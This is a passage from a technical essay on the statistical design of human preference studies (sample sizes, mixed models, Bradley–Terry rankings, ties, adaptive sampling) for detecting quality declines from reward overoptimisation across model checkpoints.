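No single term on the left can exceed the total. At correlations of 0.2 and 0.05, the study therefore needs more than 981 prompts and more than 245 raters, however many judgments it collects.

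Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, describe the same ceiling in psychology, where participants respond to stimuli such as faces or words. They found that many researchers believe that a study with enough participants is sure to have adequate power. One meta-analysis they cite covered studies with an average of 80 participants but only 12 stimuli. In their example, the conditions differ by half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect by convention. However many people participate, power cannot exceed roughly 20% with eight stimuli that account for 30% of the variance, or about 99% with 32 stimuli that account for 10%.

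Collecting more judgments from the same people also has diminishing returns. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2020), in *Power Contours*, reanalysed a gambling task in which 504 people each chose 100 cards from good or bad decks. Increasing the choices per person from 5 to 40 cut the number of people needed from 400 to 200, but going from 40 to 100 gained very little. The variances they report imply a correlation of about 0.09 between two choices by the same person.

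A crossed design, in which every rater judges the same prompts, is convenient but inefficient. Judd and colleagues point out that giving each participant different stimuli is always more powerful for the same number of responses. In their example, 30 participants give 15 responses each. A fully crossed design uses 15 stimuli, a compromise with three groups of ten participants uses 45 (a separate 15 for each group), and a design with new stimuli for every participant uses 450. With the correlations assumed above, the minimum detectable margins for a preference test would be about 18 points with 15 prompts, 12 with 45 and 9 with 450. Developers can usually find 450 prompts, even though psychologists often can't find that many suitable faces.

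Choosing more uniform prompts also lowers the 4.4-point limit. Lee found that curated benchmarks had about 1.5 times less prompt-level variance than ordinary collections of prompts. A reduction of that size would lower the limit to about 3.6 points. But Judd and colleagues warn that the result no longer generalises to the kinds of stimuli the researcher excluded.

### New prompts or a fixed benchmark

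The ceiling exists because the researcher wants to know what would happen on prompts outside the study. Miller makes this explicit by treating the questions in a test as a sample from an unseen, infinite population of questions. If the claim concerns only the 200 prompts in a benchmark, differences among them are no longer sampling error. With equal numbers of ratings on each prompt, the design effect becomes

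$$D_{\text{fixed}} = 1 - \rho_{\text{prompt}} + (m-1)\,\rho_{\text{rater}}.$$

With $\rho_{\text{prompt}} = 0.2$ and a new rater for every judgment, this is 0.8. The study can then detect a two-point loss on its 200 prompts with about 3,900 judgments, or 20 per prompt. No number of judgments on those same prompts would let it detect a two-point loss for prompts in general.

Frossard and Renaud (2020), in *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli*, illustrate the problem with analysing stimuli as fixed and then generalising beyond them. In their example, many laboratories each choose their own photographs and measure how fast people recognise landscapes. They also record whether each image file has an odd or even number of bytes, which can't affect anyone's reactions. By chance, the even-sized photographs will be slightly easier to recognise in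 some laboratories and slightly harder in others. With enough participants, nearly every laboratory finds a significant effect of file size, half of them in each direction. If the analysis treats the photographs as a sample, about 5% of laboratories find an effect, which is the intended false-positive rate.

Two equally good checkpoints would produce the same pattern. One will do slightly better by chance on any particular 200 prompts, and with enough raters that difference will be statistically significant. The difference would be real on the benchmark but wouldn't show that the lower-scoring checkpoint is worse in general.

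A fixed-prompt analysis is reasonable when only the tested prompts matter, for instance when a product uses 200 set templates. Even then, showing everyone the same pair of outputs tests only two particular images per template, and a claim about the models also requires images from new seeds. A claim that reward overoptimisation has made a model worse is normally about prompts in general, so it calls for the random-prompt analysis. Hand-picked benchmark prompts aren't a random sample, but Frossard and Renaud argue that random effects don't require one, as long as the researcher could have chosen other stimuli. The result then extends to prompts that someone might have picked in the same way, which may differ from what users type.

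### How many ratings to buy per prompt

Since new prompts are always more informative than repeated ones, the only reason to collect several ratings per prompt is cost. Let $c_p$ be the cost of a prompt, including generating the pair of outputs, and $c_r$ the cost of one rating. With a new rater for every judgment, the total cost is $P(c_p + Rc_r)$, and the variance is proportional to $\left(\rho + (1-\rho)/R\right)/P$, where $\rho$ is the prompt correlation. For any required precision, the cheapest design minimises the product

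$$(c_p + Rc_r)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{R}\right).$$

Only two terms of the expanded product depend on $R$. One is $Rc_r\rho$, which grows with $R$, and the other is $c_p(1-\rho)/R$, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_r} \times \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

Suppose a pair of images costs $0.01 to generate and a rating costs $0.10. With $\rho = 0.2$, the formula gives 0.6, so the developer should buy one rating per prompt. If a pair of video clips costs $4 and a rating costs $0.25, the formula gives eight ratings per prompt for the same $\rho$. The table shows the cost of detecting a two-point loss with 80% power at these prices.

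| Ratings per prompt | Prompts needed | Cost for images | Cost for video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,906 | $540 | $20,900 |
| 4 | 1,962 | $800 | $9,800 |
| 8 | 1,472 | $1,190 | $8,800 |
| 20 | 1,177 | $2,370 | $10,600 |

For video, the cost changes little near the optimum, which is useful because $\rho$ is rarely known beforehand and varies between datasets. The best number would be 12 if the true correlation were 0.1 and 5 if it were 0.4, but using 8 would raise the cost by only about 4% in either case.

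Rater clustering can change the best number of ratings per prompt if buying more ratings means recruiting more people who each judge $m$ pairs. In that case, $1-\rho$ in the formula becomes $1 - \rho_{\text{prompt}} + (m-1)\rho_{\text{rater}}$. With 50 judgments per rater and $\rho_{\text{rater}} = 0.05$, the best number for video rises from 8 to 16 because each rating is less informative and the study needs more of them. For images it stays at one. These formulas are approximations for balanced studies, and simulation can check them for a particular design.

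### The logistic mixed model

The decomposition above treats a yes-or-no judgment as a sum of effects, which is good enough for planning. For analysis, researchers often use a logistic mixed model, which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(y_{ij}=1)}{\Pr(y_{ij}=0)} = \beta_0 + u_i + v_j.$$

The prompt effects $u_i$ and the rater effects $v_j$ come from normal distributions with mean zero, and the software estimates the two variances. These are crossed random effects, since prompts and raters are both samples from larger populations and each rater sees many prompts. In R, the model is `newer_wins ~ 1 + (1 | prompt) + (1 | rater)`.

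The regression has no variable for which checkpoint produced the output, because the outcome already records which of the two won. The intercept $\beta_0$ is therefore the difference between the checkpoints in log-odds. If $\beta_0 = 0$, a typical rater has no preference on a typical prompt, so this is the null hypothesis to test.

This also explains why the statistical model needs only random intercepts. In a study where people grade each image separately, some prompts lead to attractive images from both generative models. A random intercept for the prompt captures this shared effect, which cancels when the analysis compares the two models. The comparison is affected by how much the difference between the models varies from prompt to prompt, and a grading study needs a random slope to capture that variation. Judd and colleagues show that, of the two variances, only the slope variance adds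 to the standard error when every stimulus appears in both conditions.

Leaving out the slopes can have serious consequences. Frossard and Renaud mention a study of preferences for faces with different make-up, whose authors retracted it solely because they had used random intercepts where the data called for a more complex structure. In a pairwise test, each judgment is already a comparison, so variation in the intercept is variation in the difference between the two models.

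The intercept exaggerates the average margin slightly. It describes a prompt and a rater in the middle of their distributions, whereas the win rate averages over all of them, including those with strong preferences. The logistic curve flattens towards 0 and 1, which pulls that average towards 50%. If $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_v^2$ are the two variances, the log-odds of the average win rate are approximately

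$$\frac{\beta_0}{\sqrt{1 + 0.35\,(\sigma_u^2+\sigma_v^2)}}.$$

With correlations of 0.2 and 0.05, an average win rate of 48% corresponds to an intercept equivalent to about 47.4%, so a two-point loss would look like one of about 2.5 points. This hardly affects the test, because the standard error grows in nearly the same proportion. However, a researcher should average the predictions over prompts and raters before comparing the result with a two-point limit.

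The normal distributions are also an assumption. If the newer checkpoint is slightly better on most prompts and much worse on a few, raters can prefer it on the typical prompt but prefer the older checkpoint on average across all judgments.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows that the choice of analysis can change a conclusion. Seven student readers compared short stories by different language models, with 20 pairs and 140 judgments for each matchup. GPT-5 in its high-effort setting beat GPT-4o in 62.9% of judgments. A binomial test on 88 wins out of 140 gives a p-value of about 0.003. The paper's logistic model, with random effects for pairs and readers, gives a 95% interval from 45.7% to 80.8%, which includes an even split.

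One reader chose the reasoning model in 37% of all pairs and another in 80%. The variance between readers exceeded the variance between pairs in 12 of the paper's 18 fitted models. The authors estimated a minimum detectable effect of about 13 points, allowing only for clustering by pair. Their median variances correspond to correlations of roughly 0.05 for pairs and 0.07 for readers. With these correlations, the minimum detectable effect would rise to about 19 points if readers were also treated as a sample. It would still be about 14 points with the same seven readers and unlimited stories.

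### Cluster-robust errors and resampling

Researchers can also keep the plain win rate and correct only its standard error. Let $r_{ij} = y_{ij} - \hat p$ be the difference between a judgment and the overall win rate. When each rater judges a prompt at most once, the two-way cluster-robust variance is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\left[\sum_i\Big(\sum_j r_{ij}\Big)^2 + \sum_j\Big(\sum_i r_{ij}\Big)^2 - \sum_{i,j} r_{ij}^2\right].$$

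The first term adds up the judgments within each prompt before squaring, so it is large when people agree about a prompt. The second does the same for raters. Both include the square of every judgment, so the third term removes the double counting. This method estimates the average win rate directly and doesn't assume normal distributions.

Miller uses the version for one kind of cluster. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes the mixed model as a model-based generalisation of it and shows that the two capture the same within-cluster covariance when the mixed model's assumptions hold. They can differ when some clusters are more strongly correlated internally than others. The mixed model has the advantage of estimating the prompt and rater variances separately, which helps in planning the next study.

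The bootstrap estimates a standard error by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data and recalculating the win rate. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) draws prompts and raters separately, with replacement, because drawing individual judgments would destroy the clustering. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains that the counts multiply. If a resample includes a rater twice and a prompt three times, each of that rater's judgments on that prompt enters six times. A rater-prompt pair is left out if either the rater or the prompt isn't drawn, so any given pair has about a 40% chance of appearing in a resample.

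According to *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011), McCullagh proved in 2000 that no exact bootstrap exists for crossed random effects, and that resampling rows and columns independently (here, prompts and raters) slightly overestimates the variance. This happens mainly because the method counts the residual variance about three times. In the example with 200 prompts and 40 raters, the standard error would be roughly 15% too large. With one rating per prompt and one judgment per rater, it would be over 70% too large, and an ordinary binomial test is better. If each prompt has one rating but raters judge many prompts, the researcher can resample only the raters, keeping each rater's judgments together.

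*Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the pigeonhole bootstrap is valid when the number of prompts and the number of raters are both large. The result doesn't cover thousands of judgments made by three people. With three raters, a resample can contain only ten possible combinations of raters, and one resample in nine consists of a single rater drawn three times.

Cluster-robust standard errors fail for the same reason. If differences between raters dominate the variance, a nominal 5% test that uses the usual critical value of 1.96 has a false-positive rate of about 12% with seven raters and 25% with three. Using a $t$ distribution instead of the normal, and correcting the variance for the small number of raters, removes most of the excess false positives, but the critical value rises to 2.45 for seven raters and 4.30 for three. Mixed models are also unreliable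 here, because a handful of raters is too few to estimate the population variance well. The estimate can even be zero, which amounts to assuming that all raters have the same taste. A team with three expert assessors can treat them as fixed and report what those three prefer. A claim about people in general needs at least dozens of raters, and more if the margin is small.

### Majority voting

Taking the majority vote on each prompt, as *Alchemist* does, leaves one outcome per prompt. This removes the clustering by prompt and can correct for an occasional careless answer. But it estimates how often a panel prefers the newer model rather than how often an individual person does.

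Individual judgments and majority votes can favor different models. Suppose the newer checkpoint wins 55% of judgments on four fifths of the prompts and 20% on the rest, where training has damaged its output. It then wins 48% of judgments overall. Panels of three, deciding by majority vote, also choose it 48% of the time, but panels of 15 choose it 52% of the time, and very large panels 80%. A majority vote ignores the margin on each prompt, so the damage counts for less as the panel grows.

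Voting also discards information. If all prompts have the same win rate, a majority vote of three raters increases the margin by half but leaves a third as many outcomes, so the study needs a third more judgments than it would with averaging. With very large panels, it needs 57% more.

When prompts differ, a majority vote by a very large panel can reduce power because it rounds the win rate on each prompt to 0 or 1. If the win rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding triples the variance between prompts, from 1/12 to 1/4. Miller uses the same calculation, applied to the probability of success on each question, to warn against making a language model's answers less random. The margin usually grows too, so power falls less than the tripled variance suggests. If the change in quality shifts the log-odds equally on every prompt, the margin grows by half and the study needs a third more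 prompts.

Averaging the ratings on each prompt and running a $t$-test on the averages accounts for clustering by prompt without these drawbacks. Neither method accounts for clustering by rater if the same people judge every prompt. The readers in the story comparison agreed only slightly more often than chance, and *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* calls their majority vote a fragile product of the particular people in the sample. A different seven readers could have reversed many of the verdicts, and a table of majority winners would not show this.

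## Bradley–Terry analysis of several checkpoints

Reward overoptimisation should appear across the checkpoints of a training run as a rise in human preference followed by a fall. Researchers usually analyse judgments on several pairs of checkpoints together by fitting the Bradley–Terry model, which places every checkpoint on a single scale of strength and helps to locate the peak. But testing for a fall after the peak takes far fewer judgments if people compare the peak checkpoint directly with a later one, and some indirect designs can give the wrong answer however many people take part.

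### Strengths, log-odds and Elo points

The model gives checkpoint $i$ a strength $u_i$ and sets

$$p_{ij} = \Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}.$$

Only differences in strength matter, so the researcher can set the base model's strength to zero. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$, the fitted strengths are those that maximise the log-likelihood

$$\ell(u) = \sum_{i<j}\left[w_{ij}\log p_{ij} + w_{ji}\log(1-p_{ij})\right].$$

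Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that the model is a logistic regression with +1 in one checkpoint's column and −1 in the other's. They also note that a checkpoint that wins all its comparisons has no finite strength estimate. Penalizing large strengths makes the estimates finite but pulls them closer together.

A win rate of 48% corresponds to a strength difference of $\log(0.48/0.52) = -0.08$. Leaderboards often convert strengths to Elo points, the scale of chess ratings. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French chatbot leaderboard, multiplies strengths by $400/\ln 10$, or about 174, so a 48% win rate is a difference of about −14 Elo points. Near an even split, each percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 Elo points.

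One judgment carries information $p(1-p)$ about the strength difference. This peaks at ¼ when the two models are evenly matched and falls to 0.16 when one wins 80% of the time. With $n$ independent judgments on a close pair, the variance of the estimated difference is therefore about $4/n$. For two models, this gives the same requirement as the binomial calculation, 4,906 judgments to detect a two-point loss.

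### What the choice of pairs costs

Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley–Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat the comparisons as an electrical circuit in which each compared pair is a wire whose conductance is the information collected on that pair. The variance of the estimated difference in strength between two checkpoints is then approximately the resistance of the whole network between them.

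Suppose that $K$ closely matched checkpoints have $n$ judgments on every pair. The direct judgments between two checkpoints estimate their difference with precision (inverse variance) $n/4$. Each of the other $K-2$ checkpoints provides an indirect comparison with precision $n/8$. These precisions add up to $nK/8$, so the variance of any estimated difference is $8/(nK)$. With six checkpoints, that is a third of the $4/n$ variance from the pair's own judgments alone.

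However, those indirect comparisons also require judgments. For a fixed total of $N$ judgments, the variance under this design is $4(K-1)/N$, compared with $4/N$ if all of them go to the pair of interest. The table gives the total needed to detect a two-point difference between two named checkpoints with 80% power, assuming independent judgments.

| Design | Total judgments |
|---|---|
| The two checkpoints directly | 4,900 |
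| Each of the two against the base model, all three close | 19,600 |
| Each of the two against the base model, which both beat 80% of the time | 30,700 |
| Six close checkpoints, all 15 pairs equally | 24,500 |
| Six close checkpoints, each against the next, to compare the first with the last | 122,700 |

Comparing all 15 pairs makes sense when nobody knows which pair matters, because the 24,500 judgments give the same precision for every pair. Fifteen separate studies would need about 73,600 judgments. An equal split across pairs is also the best choice for estimating all the strengths together when the models are evenly matched. Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe (2022), in *Optimal designs for discrete choice models via graph Laplacians*, show by simulation that an equal split becomes less efficient as the strengths spread out.

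The same arithmetic gives the smallest difference a public leaderboard can detect. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes AI Arena, where people compare images from randomly chosen models and each model receives at least 10,000 comparisons. If the models were evenly matched and the judgments independent, 10,000 comparisons per model would be just enough to detect a two-point difference between any two of them.

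### Comparing each checkpoint with the base model

A developer may compare every checkpoint with the base model and look for a falling win rate. Splitting the judgments evenly between two checkpoints doubles the variance of each estimate, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles it again, so this design needs four times as many judgments as a direct comparison. When both checkpoints beat the base 80% of the time, each judgment provides less information and the factor rises to 6.25. A two-point loss in direct comparison then appears as a drop from 80% to only 78.7% against the base.

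The design can also get the direction wrong if the Bradley–Terry model holds for each type of prompt but not for the mixture. In this example, each type makes up half the prompts.

| | Type A | Type B | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint beats base | 95% | 50% | 72.5% |
| Later checkpoint beats base | 92% | 58% | 75% |
| Later checkpoint beats earlier | 38% | 58% | 48% |

On type A, both checkpoints are so much better than the base that even a large difference between them changes their win rates against it by only three points. The later checkpoint therefore scores 2.5 points higher against the base even though it loses the direct comparison by two points. Collecting more judgments against the base would only increase confidence in the wrong conclusion that the later checkpoint is better.

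### Testing for a peak and a decline

A planned contrast is a weighted sum of strengths, $\sum c_i u_i$, with weights that sum to zero and are chosen before data collection. Suppose a researcher expects checkpoints 3 and 4 of six to be the best and 5 and 6 to be worse. The contrast is the average strength of the later two minus the average of the middle two. With all 15 pairs compared equally, its variance is $\frac{4}{nK}\sum c_i^2$, half the variance of a difference between two checkpoints, so 12,300 judgments would detect a two-point decline between the groups. Comparing only the four pairs that match a middle checkpoint with a later one lowers the total to 4,900. This is no more than a direct comparison of two checkpoints requires, and the result doesn't depend on a single unusual checkpoint.

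If the proxy reward has risen, evidence that strength declined is enough to show a quality reversal. To claim a peak, the researcher also has to show that strength rose before the decline. The one-sided tests for the rise and the decline can each use the 5% level without correction for multiple testing, because the claim of a peak requires both to be significant.

A smooth curve uses all the checkpoints. The simplest one makes strength a quadratic function of the training step $t$,

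$$u(t) = \beta_1 t + \beta_2 t^2,$$

and the regression then has two columns, for the differences in $t$ and in $t^2$. With six equally spaced checkpoints and equal comparisons, this reduces the variance of the difference between checkpoints 4 and 6 by about 40%. A negative $\beta_2$ does not establish a decline, since it can also mean that gains are slowing. The researcher has to test whether the curve falls between its peak and the last checkpoint.

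The extra precision comes from assuming a shape for how strength changes across checkpoints. If the true strengths are 0, 0.5, 0.7, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.75, a fitted quadratic falls by about 0.11 between the last two checkpoints. This implies that the last checkpoint's win rate against the one before it is 2.6 percentage points below 50%, when the two are actually equal. Fang and colleagues mention more flexible models in which strength varies over time, but these give up some of the precision. Comparing the suspected peak directly with the last checkpoint avoids the problem.

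### Choosing the peak from the same judgments

Suppose that six checkpoints are equally good and each pair receives 200 judgments. A researcher picks the highest-rated of the first five as the peak and tests whether the last is worse. On average, the chosen checkpoint will appear 1.7 points better than the last by chance. A one-sided test at the 5% level will falsely indicate a decline about 17% of the time. The usual normal approximation doesn't cover comparisons chosen from the results, and Han and colleagues prove their approximation only for pairs specified in advance.

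Raising the significance threshold corrects the false-positive rate for multiple comparisons. For five possible peaks tested against the last checkpoint, the threshold rises from 1.645 to about 2.23 standard errors, and detecting a given decline takes about 50% more judgments. If the researcher searches all 15 pairs for a difference in either direction, the threshold rises from 1.96 to about 2.85, and the study needs about 75% more judgments. Published leaderboards don't always apply a full correction. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) recalculated rank intervals from 140,000 chatbot votes, controlling the chance of any error across all the comparisons. The new intervals matched the published ones for about half the models and were wider for the rest.

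Collecting new judgments is usually better. The researcher can run a small study of all the pairs to pick a likely peak, then use most of the judgments to compare that checkpoint directly with the last one. A one-sided test on these new judgments needs about 3,900 of them to detect a two-point loss, with no correction for having selected the peak. If the researcher picks the wrong peak, the main test loses power but remains valid. The main study should also use new prompts, since a checkpoint that the first prompts happened to favor would keep that advantage if they were reused. The researcher can also use an automatic score to choose the peak without this bias, as long as nobody consults the human judgments.

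### Ties

The basic model has no place for ties. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, describe two standard extensions. With $\pi_i = e^{u_i}$, the Rao–Kupper model sets

$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\nu\pi_j}, \qquad \nu \ge 1,$$

and treats a tie as a difference too small for the rater to notice. The Davidson model sets

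$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j+\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}, \qquad \nu \ge 0,$$

and gives the remaining probability to ties. In both, a larger $\nu$ means more ties, and ties become rarer as the difference in strength grows.

Under the Davidson model, the non-tied judgments follow the ordinary Bradley–Terry model exactly, so discarding ties leaves the strength difference unchanged. The Rao–Kupper model and counting each tie as half a win both put the difference on a different scale. If 21% of answers are ties and the newer checkpoint wins 48% of the rest, the difference is −14 Elo points under Davidson, −11.5 under Rao–Kupper and −11 with half-wins. *Bernini* (2026), which ranks video models from human votes, and *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), which does the same for browser games built by AI agents, both count ties as half-wins. The Elo gaps in *Bernini* therefore aren't directly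 comparable with those in *What Wins a Vote?*, which uses only decisive votes. As in a two-model test, the change of scale barely affects significance, but software that applies the usual binomial variance to half-wins overstates the standard error by about 12% at this tie rate.

Ameli and colleagues found that using one value of the tie parameter $\nu$ for all pairs gave errors above 10% when predicting ties on Chatbot Arena. Letting $\nu$ vary between pairs reduced the errors by two orders of magnitude. Comparisons of checkpoints may also need a varying $\nu$, since neighbouring checkpoints can produce nearly identical pictures from the same seed, while distant ones rarely do.

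### Prompts, raters and published intervals

With several checkpoints, prompt and rater effects have to belong to each checkpoint separately. For prompt $q$ and rater $r$, the log-odds become

$$(u_i + a_{iq} + b_{ir}) - (u_j + a_{jq} + b_{jr}).$$

Here $a_{iq}$ is how much better or worse checkpoint $i$ does on prompt $q$ than its average, and $b_{ir}$ is the same quantity for rater $r$. A bootstrap over prompts and raters should keep a prompt's judgments on different checkpoint pairs together. *Bernini* and *What Wins a Vote?* resample individual votes, so their intervals don't account for shared prompts or raters.

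*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared seven text-to-speech systems in ten Indian languages. It collected over 120,000 comparisons from 1,915 raters on 5,357 sentences, an average of about 22 per sentence and 63 per rater. The leading system, Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS, was in 46,023 comparisons, and its rating had an interval of ±3 Elo points. Independent judgments would give about ±3.2, so the published interval appears to make almost no allowance for clustering. The design effect is probably smaller than in a two-model test with the same number of judgments per sentence and per rater, because judgments on one sentence usually involve different pairs of systems. The published data summaries don't show how large it is.

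The study ranks one system above another only if their intervals don't overlap, so Eleven Labs v3 and Sonic 3 share second place although their scores differ by 5.5 Elo points. If the judgments were independent, the 95% interval for that difference would be about ±3.6 points, and the difference would be significant. Researchers testing for a decline should calculate the interval for the difference and account for clustering.

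### Letting the results choose the next pair

Many leaderboards use the votes so far to decide which models to compare next. According to *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026), Chatbot Arena favours pairs expected to reduce the uncertainty in its Bradley–Terry scores. *K-Sort Arena* (2024), a platform for image and video models, shows more than two outputs at once and balances testing models with uncertain scores against testing promising ones. Its evidence that this converges faster comes from simulations. The human study of video models in *RAVEN-Eval* (2026) first compares every model, then favours pairs whose scores are close and still uncertain.

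Choosing pairs adaptively helps find the best checkpoint, since clearly inferior ones soon stop receiving comparisons. But stopping when the ranking settles can end the study too early. *RAVEN-Eval* checks after every ten new pairs and stops when the last three rankings have correlations above 0.95 and the average uncertainty is low. Among seven models, swapping two neighbours still leaves a rank correlation of 0.96, so the study could stop with the two most important checkpoints in the wrong order. Anand and colleagues found that about 100 raters gave a stable ranking of their seven systems, but the intervals at that point were 21 Elo points wide on average, while a two-point loss in win rate is only 14 Elo points.

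Choosing pairs adaptively can also change which checkpoint ranks first, even with unlimited data. In the example with two types of prompt, equal sampling of the three pairs puts the earlier checkpoint slightly ahead, but the later one leads if nine tenths of the judgments involve the base model. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, explain that this happens when the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit, because pairs sampled more often have more influence. They weight each judgment by the inverse of the probability that its pair was chosen, as does *3D GameDev Arena*. The platform has to record those probabilities and keep all of them above zero. The weights remove the effect of the sampling rule, but the ranking is still a compromise between pairs whose results no single set of scores can fit.

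Sargent and colleagues also add predictions from an AI judge and use the human judgments to correct its bias. In large samples this never increases the variance, and in their synthetic experiments it cut costs by up to 53%. A proxy reward could serve as the judge in a test for overoptimisation, but it would save little if training had made it less predictive of individual human choices.

### Preferences that do not fit one scale

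The Bradley–Terry model assumes strong stochastic transitivity. If checkpoint A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A's win rate against C must be at least the larger of those two rates. The model therefore cannot represent a rock-paper-scissors cycle, though groups of raters can produce one. Six checkpoints have 15 pairwise win rates, and the model has five free strengths. The ten remaining degrees of freedom allow a test of fit, but a small study may fail to detect a misfit large enough to hide a two-point loss.

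When all pairs of six close checkpoints receive equal numbers of judgments, the direct judgments on a pair contribute one third of the weight in the Bradley–Terry estimate of their difference. Suppose people prefer the earlier checkpoint by two points in direct comparisons, but indirect comparisons through the other four checkpoints favour the later one by two points. The model will put the later checkpoint ahead by about 0.7 points. *Bernini* publishes its full table of pairwise win rates so that readers can check direct results without relying on the model. For a claim of quality reversal, the direct comparison should be the main analysis.

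Strengths can also differ by type of prompt. In Anand and colleagues' study, Sonic 3 led Bulbul v3 Beta by 37 Elo points on sentences with numbers and symbols written out as words, but by only one point when the symbols were left in. Fitting separate strengths for each type and averaging them in stated proportions keeps each type's weight from depending on how often it was sampled.

Even a correct average win rate doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one checkpoint to another. Suppose the newer checkpoint wins 56% of judgments on nine tenths of prompts and 5% on the remaining tenth. Its overall win rate is 50.9%, but its average log-odds of winning is −0.08, the same as if it won 48% of judgments on every prompt. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) shows that one judgment per combination of user and task can't reliably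 recover the ranking by average utility, however many users take part. The number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

The advice to collect one rating per prompt is right for estimating how often people prefer the newer checkpoint, but measuring the average strength of preference requires the same person to judge the same prompt more than once. Aiyer and Shao's result assumes that these repeated answers are independent, which is doubtful when a rater remembers the two pictures.

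## Simulations of more prompts against more ratings per prompt

When new prompts cost little, the allocation formula gives one rating per prompt. Researchers who have simulated this choice give conflicting advice. One group, which ranks systems by their average scores, recommends a single rating per item. Another, which tests how closely a model reproduces people's answers to each item, finds that as many as 100 can be better. A pairwise win rate is an average, so it is better to add prompts than ratings per prompt when estimating it.

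### Resampling translators' ratings

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly 140,000 real ratings of machine translation. Professional translators marked the errors in each translation, and fixed weights converted those errors into a score. The data cover 181 documents, with 15 systems translating into German and 13 into Chinese. Three translators from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese scored every system's version of each document.

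Each simulated study takes a subset of these ratings and ranks the systems by average score. Riley and colleagues then compare two simulated studies of the same design. The second study reproduces the first if, for every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first, the same system has the better average in the second, even if the second difference is not significant. The stable ranking probability is the share of ordered pairs of studies in which this happens.

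Riley and colleagues then compared two designs with the same total number of ratings. One used $n$ documents with one rating per translation, and the other used $n/2$ documents with two. They simulated 100 studies at each size, drawing a new sample of documents for each study. The single-rated studies were consistently more stable in both languages.

The design effect predicts this result. With a prompt correlation of 0.2 and a new rater for every judgment, collecting two ratings per prompt instead of one raises the number of judgments needed by a fifth. Riley and colleagues say the best choice depends on whether raters or documents cause more noise. But when the goal is to estimate an average and raters' workloads stay the same, the main source of noise affects only the size of the advantage from using more prompts.

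Stable ranking probability is a poor substitute for power. A study that finds no significant differences counts as stable because it has nothing to reproduce. With only two models, the measure never falls below about 97%, whatever the sample size. A test with 200 independent judgments and a true loss of two points would score 97%, although its power is 9%. The measure becomes informative when it covers many pairs, such as the 105 pairs of German systems. Riley and colleagues also tried about a dozen other measures, including ordinary rank correlations, and reached the same recommendations.

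In the Chinese data, rankings were more stable when a few raters did most of the rating, while in the German data they were more stable when raters shared the work equally. Pairs of Chinese raters agreed closely on the overall ranking (an average rank correlation of 0.85, against 0.69 for German) but less on single documents (0.29 against 0.40). A Chinese rater who scored a whole block of documents therefore produced much the same ranking as another would have. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal workloads and warn that designs that make rankings less variable might also make them less accurate.

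Stability also depended heavily on which translations each rater scored. Giving one rater every system's version of a document roughly doubled stability in the German data, compared with assigning translations freely. A pairwise test already has this advantage because each rater sees both outputs.

### Simulating answers to each item

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) studies a different kind of comparison. Two models predict how people will answer each item, such as how toxic they will find a comment, and the researcher wants to know which model's predictions are closer to the human answers.

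The simulator first gives each item a mean and a standard deviation, drawn from distributions fitted to one of seven real datasets, which include offensive tweets and product reviews. It then draws $K$ human responses for the item and $K$ responses from each model. Model A's responses come from the same distribution as the human ones. For model B, the simulator shifts the item's mean by a random amount between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$. Model A is therefore better by construction, and a good study design should detect this.

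Two of their metrics are relevant here. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the distance between a model's mean response and the human mean on each item, averaged over items. "Wins" is the share of items on which model A's mean is closer to the human mean than model B's. Despite the name, raters don't choose between two outputs. A design succeeds if its average one-sided p-value is below 0.05, which corresponds to a power of about 75% if the test statistic is roughly normal.

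Homan and colleagues conclude that 5 to 10 responses per item are too few for many common metrics. On the toxicity data with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the fewest responses that sufficed for MAE was 2,000, from 20 items with 100 responses each. Halving $\varepsilon$ raised this to 10,000, again with 100 per item. On a set of political tweets, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ required 20,000 responses. With 1,000 items, MAE required at least 25 raters per item. A large hate-speech corpus was an exception, where 10 responses per item were best at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a single response was best at $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

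The 2023 workshop paper *How Many Raters Do You Need?* had studied the same trade-off with a simpler simulator. It found that comparing two models that perform similarly takes more annotators than researchers typically recruit. The later paper concludes that the best way to divide a budget depends on the metric, with MAE favouring more responses per item and Wins favouring more items.

The later paper's tables only partly support the claim about Wins. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $0.1$, Wins usually did best with 100 responses per item, just as MAE did. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the best number of responses per item was lower for Wins than for MAE on five of the seven datasets and equal on the other two. On the toxicity data, it was 5 for Wins and 50 for MAE. So "more items for Wins" is a fair summary only when the models differ clearly.

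### Following the same raters across items

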